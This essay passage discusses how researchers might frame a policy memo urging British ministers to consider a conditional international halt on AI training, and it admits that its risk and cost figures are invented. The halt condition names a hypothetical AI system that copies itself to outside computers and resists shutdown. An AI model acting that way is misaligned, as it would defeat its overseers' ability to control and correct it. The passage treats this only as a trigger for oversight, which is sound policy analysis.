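> AI has great benefits but also serious risks. Governments should work together to make sure companies develop it responsibly and with appropriate safeguards.

Almost anyone could sign this, including the heads of AI companies, and no minister would think less of the researchers for it. But a minister could reply that the government already does all of this. The researchers keep their access but give up the proposal. If a crisis comes, officials will have no plan for a halt, and nobody will be able to show that ministers had the chance to prepare one.

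A third version puts the halt beside two milder options based on what Burnham and the Commons committee proposed. All the estimates in it are invented.

> We think there is about a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI within ten years, with catastrophic results. Our individual estimates range from 2% to 30%. We ask ministers to compare three options. Under option A, companies would report incidents and admit independent assessors, which would cost Britain £30 million a year and leave a 9% risk. Option B would also let a British regulator pause high-risk training in this country, leaving an 8% risk at a cost of £150 million a year and some lost investment. Under option C, countries would also agree on a conditional international halt, leaving a 5% risk at a cost to Britain of £250 million a year, plus about £10 billion if a halt occurred. The halt would begin if official testers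 in two countries found that an AI system could copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Governments would then stop all training above an agreed size and inspect large data centres. Training would resume when the testers confirmed that developers could reliably shut such systems down. We recommend C, but we know that no major government would accept it today, and the United States and China would first have to agree on inspections. We ask ministers to adopt A and begin talks on inspections this year.

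This version gives ministers a decision to make and leaves a record of it. It states the danger without claiming certainty. A minister who thinks the tests will never find such a system can support option C and expect to lose little by it. If ministers refuse option C, they can still adopt A or B, and officials will at least have read a description of how a halt would work.

The memo also gives critics more to attack. The remaining risk of 5% rests on the researchers' judgement, and a company's economists could produce a very different figure for the cost of a halt. A system might become uncontrollable without first failing the stated test. Ministers may adopt option A, announce that they have followed expert advice and never mention option C again. The researchers can make this harder by publishing the memo with their recommendation.

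The memo is also too long to repeat. García Martínez found that lawmakers are reluctant to speak about an argument they cannot easily recall, so the researchers need a short version for public use: "Governments should agree now on the test results that would make them stop training more powerful AI." This omits the costs but includes the halt and its condition, so a minister who later reads the memo will not find a demand that the sentence left out.
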